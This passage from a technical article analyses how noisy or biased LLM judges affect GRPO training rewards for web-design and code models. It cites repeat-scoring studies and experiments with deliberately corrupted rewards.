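The examples alone account for about two thirds of the gain in functional success and two fifths of the gain in visual grade. The jump in error-free rendering appears only with both stages. The experiment doesn't show how much the visual judge contributed, because every version with reinforcement learning also gave a score of zero to sites that failed to build.

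The final visual grade of 3.94 is slightly above that of much larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.90. But GPT-4o gave both the training rewards and these grades, so the model had been trained for 400 steps to raise this judge's scores. Human ratings are a more informative check. Three front-end developers rated 101 generated sites, and their combined ratings had a correlation of 0.762 with the reward. That is good agreement across different requests, though it may be weaker among the 16 similar attempts in a GRPO group.

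**ReLook** multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

reward = visual score × length factor

The visual score ranges from 0 to 1 in training and is 0 if any of the three screenshots is invalid. The length factor is 1 for outputs below 12,000 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000. An output of 13,000 tokens with a visual score of 0.7 therefore receives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. During training, the share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% to about 80%.

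The model can also get written feedback from the judge, revise its page and have it scored again. The visual score for the whole attempt is the average over these rounds. Because revisions sometimes made pages worse, Li and colleagues first tried a penalty for falling scores. This made the model revise less often, so they switched to a rule they call Forced Optimization. The system accepts a revision only if its score is strictly higher than the best so far, and it allows up to ten attempts. It requires no minimum margin and does not rescore the winning revision.

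With a noisy judge, a revision can pass this rule without being an improvement. Suppose ten revisions are all as good as the first version, and the eleven scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The first version then has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest. In the other 10 cases, the system accepts a revision because of a lucky score, which then enters the reward. Ties would lower that rate, since the rule rejects them. Scoring each winner again and using only the new score would remove the advantage of a lucky first draw.

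Forced Optimization still seemed to help, at least when the model could consult the critic during the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each version of the model from 0 to 100 on a sample of 300 tasks from the benchmark ArtifactsBench. The untrained Qwen model got 21.59. Training with the visual score raised this to 24.89, adding the zero for invalid screenshots raised it to 25.84, and adding Forced Optimization raised it to 27.88. Without the critic, that last version scored 25.44, not much above the 24.89 from training with the visual score alone.

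These gains are more convincing because the model that measured them was not the one used as the judge in training. Five annotators also compared pages from ReLook and the untrained model on 100 tasks, and the majority chose ReLook on 50, the untrained model on 20 and neither on 30. On a benchmark of front-end unit tests, the full system raised the pass rates of both Qwen and Llama, while the visual reward alone raised Llama's from 57.50% to 61.75% but lowered Qwen's from 65.00% to 63.25%.

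**AesCoder** divides the work between three components that its creators call agents, and names the combination with GRPO "GRPO-AR", for agentic reward:

reward = 0.1 × execution + 0.8 × static aesthetics + 0.1 × interactive aesthetics

The execution agent is a syntax checker that gives +1 or −1. It uses a set of HTML rules because browsers display many faulty pages without reporting an error. If the page passes, GPT-5 scores a full-page screenshot, while GPT-4o clicks through the site and awards up to three points.

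The effect of each weight depends on the scale of its score. On their original ranges, the static score could change the reward by 80 points (0.8 × 100) and the interactive score by only 0.3, so the interactive score would matter only when the static scores were almost tied. If all the scores ran from 0 to 1, the static score would count eight times as much as the interactive score. Under either scaling, most of the reward, and probably most of its noise, comes from one model's rating of one image.

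Xiao and colleagues compared this reward with a simpler one, in which a model read the page's code and scored it without seeing the page. These are their results for the 4-billion-parameter model on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 web design tasks.

| Training | Static score (out of 100) | Interactive score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.26 | 0.67 |
| Examples only | 78.13 | 0.62 |
| Examples, then rewards from reading the code | 79.03 | 0.71 |
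| Examples, then the full agentic reward | 81.92 | 1.04 |

Rendering the page and clicking on it gave better training than reading the code, especially for interaction, where the examples alone had not helped. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which component was responsible. OpenDesign also scores pages with the same static and interactive agents that supplied the training reward. On its static score, the small model narrowly beat GPT-5 (81.03) and Claude Sonnet 4 (81.05).

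In human comparisons on 100 tasks, AesCoder won a little over 55% of the time against two open models of about 30 billion parameters, and close to half the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Human raters therefore did not see the same lead. Matching such large models is impressive for a model of this size, though with 100 tasks a difference of a few points could be chance.

### Turning the temperature down to zero

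The obvious way to stop a judge from changing its mind is to stop it from choosing words at random. A model gives each candidate token a raw score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature, T:

probability of a token = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

Suppose the judge has only two candidate tokens, "clean", with a raw score of 2.0, and "sparse", with 1.8. The probability of "clean" is 55% at temperature 1, 57% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.1. At temperature zero, the judge always takes the token with the highest score, so it would write "clean" every time.

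Even then, a model that a company serves to many customers can give different analyses and grades for the same screenshot and prompt, though in principle they should be identical. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

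To score each possible next token, a language model adds up thousands of terms, and the hardware splits each sum into parts that it computes in parallel. To save money, the server also processes requests from several customers together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on traffic and can change how the hardware splits the sums, which changes the last digits of the raw scores. Most of the time this has no effect, but if "clean" and "sparse" are almost exactly tied, it can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the analysis can then differ between runs. Developers who run the judge on their own machines can force a fixed order of addition, which usually slows the model, but customers of a hosted model normally can't.

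*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much the temperature setting contributes to the variation between repeated scores. Language models on Amazon's hosting service graded school essays, including 977 Portuguese ones on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge graded every essay three times at temperature 0.7. For 11 of the judges, the study also repeated the grading of 125 essays at temperature zero. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. Only one judge gave fully repeatable scores at temperature zero.

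Those percentages are shares of variance, the square of the standard deviation, so they overstate how much the remedy reduces the typical error. For the judge at the bottom of the range, 62% of the variance remained, so the typical error between repeats fell only to 79% of its former size, the square root of 0.62. For the more expensive judges, the temperature explained 44% to 61% of the variance, which leaves 62% to 75% of the typical error. The audit doesn't identify the source of the rest, but the arithmetic of batching is a likely one. A website's scores would also vary because of screenshots and agents, and the judge's temperature has no effect on that variation.

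Temperature also had little effect on how strict the judges were. No judge's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 219 points. Changing the model version had a larger effect than changing the temperature, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If a provider made such a change halfway through a training run, a uniform drop in scores would cancel out within each GRPO group, but the average reward would fall suddenly even though the designs had not got worse.

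### A repeatable score can still be arbitrary

Removing randomness would be worthwhile if the remaining score were the judge's best estimate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this by having three open-weight judges decide whether news summaries were factually consistent with their articles. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy against human labels, which is the average of their accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones.

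| Judge | Average single run | Run-to-run standard deviation | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 2.06 | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8% | 0.50 | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 0.32 | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Agreement with people fell for all three judges when sampling was switched off, which Haldar and Hockenmaier describe as a trade-off between consistency and performance. But the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, none larger than the normal variation between runs. A more cautious reading is that a judge without sampling is about as accurate as a single run with it. Combining three sampled runs did better than either.

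That result makes sense if a fixed score is thought of as one draw from the judge's range of possible opinions. Suppose a judge grades two bakery pages from 0 to 5, and sampling would give these grades:

| Page | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Average | Most likely grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0% | 45% | 40% | 15% | 3.70 | 3 |
| Y | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0% | 3.45 | 4 |

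The judge's average grade is higher for page X, but a judge that always returns its most likely grade will put Y a full point ahead every time. If the judge writes an analysis before grading, temperature zero doesn't guarantee the most likely grade. The judge picks the most likely token at each step, so a slightly higher probability for "clean" than for "sparse" in the first sentence can determine the grade several paragraphs later.

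A developer could get the same perfect repeatability by running the judge on a page once at a normal temperature, saving the score and reusing it whenever the page came up again. Saving the score wouldn't make it more accurate. In terms of the earlier sum, the noise would become bias, which averaging can't reduce.

Even if a judge gives each page the same score on every repeat, its error may behave like noise from one page to the next. Suppose two rollouts are identical except that one has its headline two pixels lower. That shift might be enough to change the judge's description from "clean" to "sparse" and lower the grade by a point. GRPO would then train on a score difference that has almost nothing to do with the quality of the pages.

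A better test is therefore to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the results stay the same. Sunkavalli did this by rewording the grading instructions. The order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese essays, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but changed more for the English essays, with a correlation of 0.56.

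## How much the score of one output varies

Most repeat-scoring experiments start from a saved answer or image, so they measure the judge's own noise without variation from rendering or clicking. The statistics they report also differ from one experiment to another, which makes some results look further apart than they are.

### Text answers

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their three open-weight judges three times with the same prompt and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary matched its article, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Alpha was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively, on 761 conversations from MT-Bench, where the judges picked the better of two chatbots or called a tie. Self-agreement stayed about the same in early trials with up to ten runs. This is expected, because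 alpha measures how well single runs match each other, and extra runs only make that measurement more precise.

Qwen's verdicts were more consistent than a reader might expect from an alpha of 0.56. It gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations. On the other 38.7%, at least one of the three runs differed from the most frequent verdict, so the average flip rate was at least 13%.

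Yagubyan found almost the same flip rate, a mean of 13.6%, with a very different design. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, and the judges scored both answers at about 9.3 out of 10.

Few questions had a flip rate close to that mean. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight questions. Each also had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question where its most frequent verdict came up in only 44% of the trials. A flip rate above 50% is possible only because the judge could also call a tie.

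Some of these flips may come from the order of the answers rather than from random noise. Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between trials, so a judge that favours whichever comes first would change its verdict when the order changed. With the temperature at zero and ten trials per pair, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The same judges also scored each answer on its own 50 times, from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the typical standard deviation between repeats was 0.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85 (0.6 × √2). On average, the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. A single pair of scores was therefore very weak evidence of which answer the judge would favor over many repeats.

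Both studies used judges that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and neither tested them on images. Scores vary less in more recent work on visual outputs, though the results are not uniform.

### Pixel art

*PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models draw pixel art by writing code. Its judge, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, receives the task, some scoring advice, a reference image and one artwork, and returns a whole number from 0 to 100. To measure the judge's noise, the researchers drew 12 tasks at random and had it score each task's 12 competing artworks, 144 in all, three more times with identical text and images.

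The standard deviation of an artwork's three scores averaged 1.94 points. Two scores of the same artwork were within 2 points of each other 62.5% of the time and within 5 points 87.7% of the time. The average standard deviation varied by task, from 0.91 to 3.37 points.

A variation of two points in a hundred was enough to change the rankings. Hong and colleagues compared the order of each task's 12 artworks between passes using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. Tau averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

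This is because many of the artworks had nearly equal scores. Hong and colleagues report how often pairs changed order when their scores were at least 0, 3, 5 or 10 points apart in the earlier pass. Subtracting each group from the larger one before it gives approximate figures for each band of score differences.

| Gap in the earlier pass | Comparisons | Order reversed | Tie appeared or disappeared |
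| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 points | 549 | 24% | 29% |
| 3 or 4 points | 318 | 14% | 9% |
| 5 to 9 points | 539 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 points or more | 970 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

When two artworks were less than 3 points apart, the judge repeated its ordering less than half the time. When they were 10 or more points apart, it almost never changed the ordering. The judge could therefore separate good work from bad very reliably, but it gave little dependable information about which of two similar works was better.

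### Furnished rooms

*GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scores 3D rooms that language models have furnished. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, works as an agent. It decides which objects and relationships to check, takes measurements, requests extra camera views and records the defects it confirms. A formula then turns the defects into a score from 0 to 100.

The judge evaluated 12 rooms five times each. The standard deviation of a room's scores ranged from 0.4 to 7.3 points, with a median of 2.9. The median gap between a room's highest and lowest scores was 7.2 points. In the most extreme case, a room by Claude Opus 5 scored 54.5 in one evaluation and 71.7 in another.

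The scoring formula helps explain such jumps. Suppose a room has 20 objects and the judge finds one fault, a chair that is awkward to use. The room's score for function drops from 100 to 77.5. Function makes up 32% of the total, so the total drops by 7.2 points. If the judge rates the chair as unusable instead of awkward, the total drops by 16.4 points. So a single finding that appears in one evaluation but not the next can produce a gap as large as most of those observed. In all 12 rooms, the number of confirmed defects changed between repeats on at least one criterion.

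Even so, the intraclass correlation was 0.92, because the rooms' average scores differed widely, from 54.9 to 97.7. Between pairs of repeats, the rank correlation of the 12 rooms' scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.98.

Cao and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5 as the judge on six of the rooms. The median standard deviation of its scores was 0.1 points, against 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same rooms. This is the clearest evidence that noise depends on the judge, since the rooms, the procedure and the formula stayed the same, although six rooms is a small sample. It isn't evidence that Fable's scores were more accurate. Fable scored every room higher than Sol did, by 4.8 points on average, and the largest difference, 16.8 points, was on a room that Fable had designed. With so few rooms, the researchers could not tell whether either judge favours designs from its own model family.

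### Slides and web pages

In *PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rebuild scientific flow diagrams as editable PowerPoint slides. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, first checks that each slide is legible and preserves the process in the diagram. A slide that fails either check gets zero. If the slide passes both, the judge lists its remaining defects, and fixed rules convert these into a score out of 100.

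Pass/fail decisions and detailed scores vary from run to run in very different ways. Luna judged 200 slides and gave the same pass/fail decision in all three rounds for 87.5% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a lower reasoning setting, did so for 86.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra for 81%. Among 1,645 slides by GPT-6 Astra that had passed all three rounds, the median gap between a slide's highest and lowest detailed scores was 1.25 points, and 95% of the gaps were no larger than 7.5 points.

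A changed pass/fail decision affects the score far more. Astra's passing slides averaged about 95 points, so a slide that passes in one round and fails in the next would drop from about 95 to zero. The decision differed among the three rounds for about one in ten of Astra's 2,500 slides. PPTBench reduces the effect of these differences by requiring a slide to pass at least two of the three rounds. When the researchers collected a second set of three rounds for the 200 slides, the majority decision was the same in both sets for 96% of them.

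The detailed scores also varied less between rounds than the reasons given for them. Among the passing slides that drew a complaint about uneven spacing between boxes, 73% drew it in only one round. For unexpected line breaks, which are easier to see, the share was 7%. The judge can evidently find different small faults on each reading and still give a similar total.

There is less evidence for web pages. *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building pages that borrow particular features from reference sites, such as the colours of one and the layout of another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored pages for a sample of 32 tasks three times, from identical screenshots and browser measurements. The correlation between repeats reached 0.92, so pages that scored high in one run tended to score high in the others. The correlation doesn't show how many points a typical page's score moved,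 and it would be unchanged if every page scored five points lower in one run. Programs check about an eighth of RefCraft's scored criteria and give the same results for the same inputs, which probably makes the scores somewhat steadier.

### Why the figures differ

To put some of the results on a common scale, the table converts Yagubyan's 10-point scores to 100 points. It also estimates a standard deviation for PPTBench from the average difference of 1.6 points between two rounds, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

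| Judge | What it scored | Scores per item | Typical standard deviation, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Chat answers | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Furnished rooms | 5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pixel art | 3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Details of slides that passed every round | 3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Six of the furnished rooms | Several | 0.1 |

Judges' scores may have become steadier as models improved, but none of these studies gave the same designs to an old judge and a new one. The tasks, instructions and scales all changed along with the models.

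**The scale** alone can make a large difference, because coarse grades add noise to borderline cases, and a yes/no scale is the coarsest. *INFOEDIT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing infographics, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether the requested change was made and whether everything else was preserved. The edit succeeds only if both answers are yes. Suppose that, for one edit, the judge would answer yes to each question in 95% of calls, and that the two answers are independent. The edit would then succeed in about 90% of calls. If success scores 100 and failure scores zero, the standard deviation is about 30 points, even though the judge gives the same answer to each question 95% of the time. For an edit that is plainly right or plainly wrong, the standard deviation would be close to zero.

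**The instructions** matter too. On ten of the questions, Yagubyan compared two prompts that asked for the same judgement in different words, with 20 trials each. A question's flip rate changed by 13.4 percentage points on average. Much of that could be chance, because 20 trials give only a rough estimate of a flip rate, but it is a reason not to assume that a noise figure measured with one prompt applies to another. For 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the most frequent verdict also changed with the wording.

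**How close the outputs are in score** affects every measure that depends on order or on shares of variance. GREP's intraclass correlation, for example, is high because the rooms' average scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, while the typical noise is 4.2 points (the square root of the average variance).

For training, the relevant comparison is between several attempts by one model at one task. Hong and colleagues' data come close to this, because three of their models drew each of the 100 tasks three times. After removing the judge's noise, they estimated how much a model's score on the same task varied between attempts. The last column below adds back judge noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

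| Source of the artworks | Standard deviation between artworks for one task | Resulting reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve different models | About 10 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, three attempts | 9.8 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three attempts | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6 Astra, three attempts | 3.7 | 0.77 |

The best of the three models was also the most consistent, so the same judge was least reliable at telling that model's attempts apart. If a model becomes more consistent during training, a judge that was precise enough at the start may not be by the end. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the calculation assumes that the judge's scores are equally noisy for all three, but it shows why a reliability figure from a mixed benchmark can overstate how reliable the judge will be in training.

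The choice of statistic accounts for some of the remaining differences. The gap between the highest and lowest score grows with the number of repeats. With bell-shaped noise, it averages 1.7 standard deviations for three scores and 2.3 for five. GREP's ranges would therefore look larger than PPTBench's even if the two judges were equally noisy. The largest range among 12 rooms also reflects the worst case more than a typical one.

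### Steady averages, unsteady scores

A benchmark usually reports a model's average over many tasks, and averaging removes most of the noise. If the errors are independent:

noise in an average = noise in one score / √(number of scores)

If the noise is 2 points per artwork, an average over 100 artworks has noise of 2 / √100, or 0.2 points. Hong and colleagues estimated noise of 0.15 to 0.27 points in the averages for their 12 model configurations. In simulated repeats of the scoring, 62 of the 66 pairs of configurations kept their order at least 99% of the time. They concluded that scoring each artwork once is enough for a leaderboard, which is reasonable even though the order of the 12 artworks within a task often changed.

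Cao and colleagues have fewer items and more noise. They calculate a standard error of 1.3 points for an average over ten rooms and warn that differences of less than about 4 points between two models could come from the judge alone. In the yes/no example, averaging likewise reduces the standard deviation, from 30 points for one edit to about 1 point over the 1,000 edits in each of INFOEDIT's four tasks.

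GRPO can't use such averages because each rollout usually gets only one score. Suppose the judge's long-run averages for the four bakery pages are 78 for A, 72 for B, 70 for C and 64 for D. The table shows how often one round of scoring would put two of them in the wrong order, assuming normally distributed noise and ignoring rounding.

| Noise in one score | C scores above B | B scores above A | D scores above A | Noise in an average over 100 pages |
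| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points, about as in PixelBench | 24% | 2% | Almost never | 0.2 |
| 4.2 points, as in GREP | 37% | 16% | 1% | 0.4 |
| 6 points, as for the small text judges | 41% | 24% | 5% | 0.6 |

Even in the last row, a leaderboard based on 100 pages would be accurate to within a point or so. The training signal from this group would be much less reliable. The judge would still usually rank A above D, but it would rank B and C correctly only slightly more often than chance. A training update pools many groups, though, so some of these errors cancel out.

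### Where scores vary widely

There is good evidence that scores vary widely when small or older judges compare answers of similar quality, although most of the instability comes from a minority of questions. Scores also vary widely when they depend on a single threshold, as in PPTBench's pass/fail checks before the majority vote, and for some rooms in GREP, where one additional finding can lower the score by many points.

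It is an exaggeration for a strong recent model that rates one fixed image from 0 to 100. The bakery page at the start received scores of 72 and 66. A gap of that size would be fairly unusual for the PixelBench judge, whose score moved by more than 5 points in only 12% of repeats, but it would be ordinary between the highest and lowest of five scores from the GREP judge.

Developers may not get PixelBench's level of noise in training, however. A judge has to score every rollout, which makes a large model at a high reasoning setting expensive. WebGen-R1 and ReLook took their training rewards from judges much older than GPT-6 Astra. None of the repeat-scoring experiments tested a group of web pages that one model had written for the same prompt. A developer can run this test cheaply by taking a few such groups from the model in training, scoring every page several times with the intended judge,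 and comparing the variation in each page's scores with the variation between pages.

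## What judge noise does to the training update

How much judge noise harms a GRPO update depends on the standard deviation of true quality within the group (s_q) and the standard deviation of the judge's noise (s_e).

### From scores to advantages

If the noise is unrelated to quality, the two variances add up, and the observed scores have a spread of √(s_q² + s_e²). Their reliability, which is the intraclass correlation calculated within one group, is

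reliability = s_q² / (s_q² + s_e²)

A page's true advantage is its distance from the group's average quality, divided by s_q. GRPO can't observe s_q, so it divides by the larger spread of the observed scores. This shrinks the advantage that the page gets on average:

average advantage = true advantage × s_q / √(s_q² + s_e²) = true advantage × √reliability

The same factor, √reliability, is the correlation between observed and true advantages. The table applies it to a fairly large group with a quality spread of 4 points, assuming normally distributed noise. The PixelBench judge had noise of about 2 points, and the small text judges had about 6 points.

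| Quality spread of 4 points | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Correlation between observed and true advantages | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Average advantage of a page 4 points above the mean (true advantage +1) | +0.89 | +0.55 |
| Chance that this page gets a negative advantage | 2% | 25% |
| Chance of misordering two pages that are 4 points apart | 8% | 32% |

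For the last row, the noise in the difference between two scores is 2.8 and 8.5 points.

A noisier judge doesn't make the updates smaller, because the advantages in a group always have a standard deviation of 1 after the division. Instead, noise makes up a larger share of the variation in the advantages. The randomness in an update falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so training needs roughly 1/reliability times as many rollouts to restore the original ratio of signal to randomness. That is 1.25 times as many with noise of 2 points, and 3.25 times as many with noise of 6.

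### Equal pages still get unequal advantages

Suppose four bakery pages are equally good, with a true quality of 70, and the judge scores them 72, 69, 71 and 68. The standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages are +1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and −1.26. In the first bakery example, the best and worst pages were 14 points apart and got advantages of +1.4 and −1.4. GRPO therefore gives a 4-point difference that is pure chance almost as much weight as that 14-point difference.

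A steadier judge doesn't help with this group. If the noise were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and the advantages would stay the same. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it is usually far too small to matter.

Groups with some real differences fall in between. In the next table, the judge's noise stays at 2 points and only the differences between pages vary. The last two columns split the advantages into the part due to quality and the part due to noise, each given as a standard deviation.

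| Quality spread | Reliability | Quality part of the advantages | Noise part of the advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 4 points | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A model whose pages become more alike during training moves down this table. The pixel-art results hinted at such convergence, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect it in *Rate or Fate?*. They analyse a simplified version of GRPO in which every solution is either good or bad. Even when the reward makes no errors, the good solution that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other good ones. A page generator might similarly settle on one layout, and its later updates would then be mostly noise.

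Coarse scores have a different effect because they can produce ties, and a group whose pages all tie has no effect on the update. If four pages have true grades of 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2, and a judge with noise of 0.2 returns only whole grades, all four pages get a 4 about 83% of the time. Otherwise, usually only one page gets a different grade. Its advantage is then +1.73 or −1.73, and about three-quarters of the time it is the best or worst page in the group.

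These ties waste rollouts but rarely push the update in the wrong direction. They also protect training when all pages in a group are equally good, because rounding hides small random differences that the division would otherwise magnify. A finer scale therefore helps most while the pages still differ by more than the noise.

### Noise costs samples, but bias changes what the model learns

Training can work even with a judge that often ranks pages in the wrong order, because it pools the advantages from many groups and so averages out random errors. Even a small bias, however, adds up across those groups and affects what the model learns.

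If a judge has noise of 6 points and adds 2 points for a dark gradient background, the bonus is hard to see in one group of 16 equally good pages, half of them with the gradient. The difference between the two halves' average scores has noise of 3 points. Averaged over 100 such groups, that noise falls to 0.3 points, and the 2-point bonus is almost seven times as large. The model will learn to use gradients as dependably as it would learn a real 2-point improvement, even though the bias is only a third of the noise in a single score.

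A judge's error matters for training if it recurs whenever the model repeats some feature of a page. For example, an error that always favours colour gradients persists over many prompts. Repeatable but arbitrary errors, like the one caused by a slightly lower headline, average out if they go in different directions on different pages.

Noise can also do lasting harm when training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance closer to the reference model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with pass/fail rewards and a fixed penalty, noise strictly lowers the success rate at which training settles, however long it continues. Rad and colleagues' analysis likewise shows that moderate noise only slows training when there is no penalty, but also changes the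 endpoint when there is one.

### Experiments with wrong rewards

Researchers have tested these predictions in mathematics and programming, where they can compute the correct reward, corrupt it on purpose and evaluate the trained model with an uncorrupted test. Two papers from 2026 have contradictory titles, but they corrupted the reward in different ways.

Rad and colleagues describe a checker by one number:

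J = share of correct answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. In the paper's analysis, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore makes correct answers more common if J is positive and rarer if it is negative. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps required.

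To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. They randomly changed the pass/fail result of individual rollouts and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs that passed | Correct programs that failed | Problems solved after training |
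| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal at zero is striking, but the claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged has less support. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. By then, a J of 0.7 had reduced the improvement by over a quarter.

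Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for an entire group of 16 rollouts with some probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. Without noise, the model's average test score rose from 0.487 to 0.890. The final score was less than 0.01 lower with noise of up to 20%, and 0.02 lower with 30% noise. These estimates are uncertain: the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 0.029 below the noise-free result to 0.018 above it. At 40% noise, the best score in a run was on average 0.083 lower than without noise.

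Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage, so at 20% noise the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size. A group in which every program passes all the tests stays tied after the reversal and has no effect. The run also visited each problem about 33 times, so the correct rewards could outweigh the reversed ones. The noise never reversed the penalty for failing to produce a code block, so some of the improvement may be better formatting.

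Judge noise affects each rollout separately, and Plesner and colleagues also tested this kind of noise. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Both losses, each measured from only two runs, are larger than the loss from reversing 30% of whole groups. Individual reversals do more harm because, in a group of 16 correct programs, 10% noise has an 81% chance of giving at least one program a wrong reward. If exactly one reward is wrong, that program's advantage is −3.9.

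Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers, which stay wrong each time training returns to the problem. They used a dataset from earlier work claiming that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely incorrect answers as from correct ones. They checked it by hand and with GPT-5 Pro and other software, then removed 16.4% of the supposedly incorrect answers, mostly because these were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on the remaining 12,769 problems.

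When every training answer was wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than after training on correct answers, and about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. With 10% of answers wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. The wrong answers came from the same model's earlier mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct answers, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the worse run was going better.

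Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for writing database queries, found errors in 62% of them, and corrected them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected set.

Two other experiments help separate the effects. El Mansouri and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics while randomly passing 10% of wrong answers and failing 20% of correct ones. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with 25% of all results reversed at random.

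| Experiment | How the reward was wrong | Loss compared with clean rewards, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups reversed 30% of the time | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of individual rollouts reversed | 3.6 |
| Rad and colleagues | 20% of wrong programs passed, 10% of correct ones failed | 2.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | 10% of wrong answers passed, 20% of correct ones failed | 4.9 |
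| Kang and colleagues | 25% of individual results reversed | 5.2, partly because training was shorter |
| Zhu and Kang | The same wrong reference answer every time, for 10% of problems | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | The same wrong reference answer every time, for all problems | 9.8 |

The tasks and models differ too much to rank these losses. At 10%, though, the fixed wrong answers did less damage than random errors on individual rollouts did in the other experiments, so the results don't support a simple rule that random errors are harmless and repeated ones disastrous. More training can make up for random errors, but it only reinforces a wrong answer. "Good enough" and "destructive" are fair descriptions of the experiments behind them, but not of imperfect rewards in general.

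### From pass/fail labels to design scores

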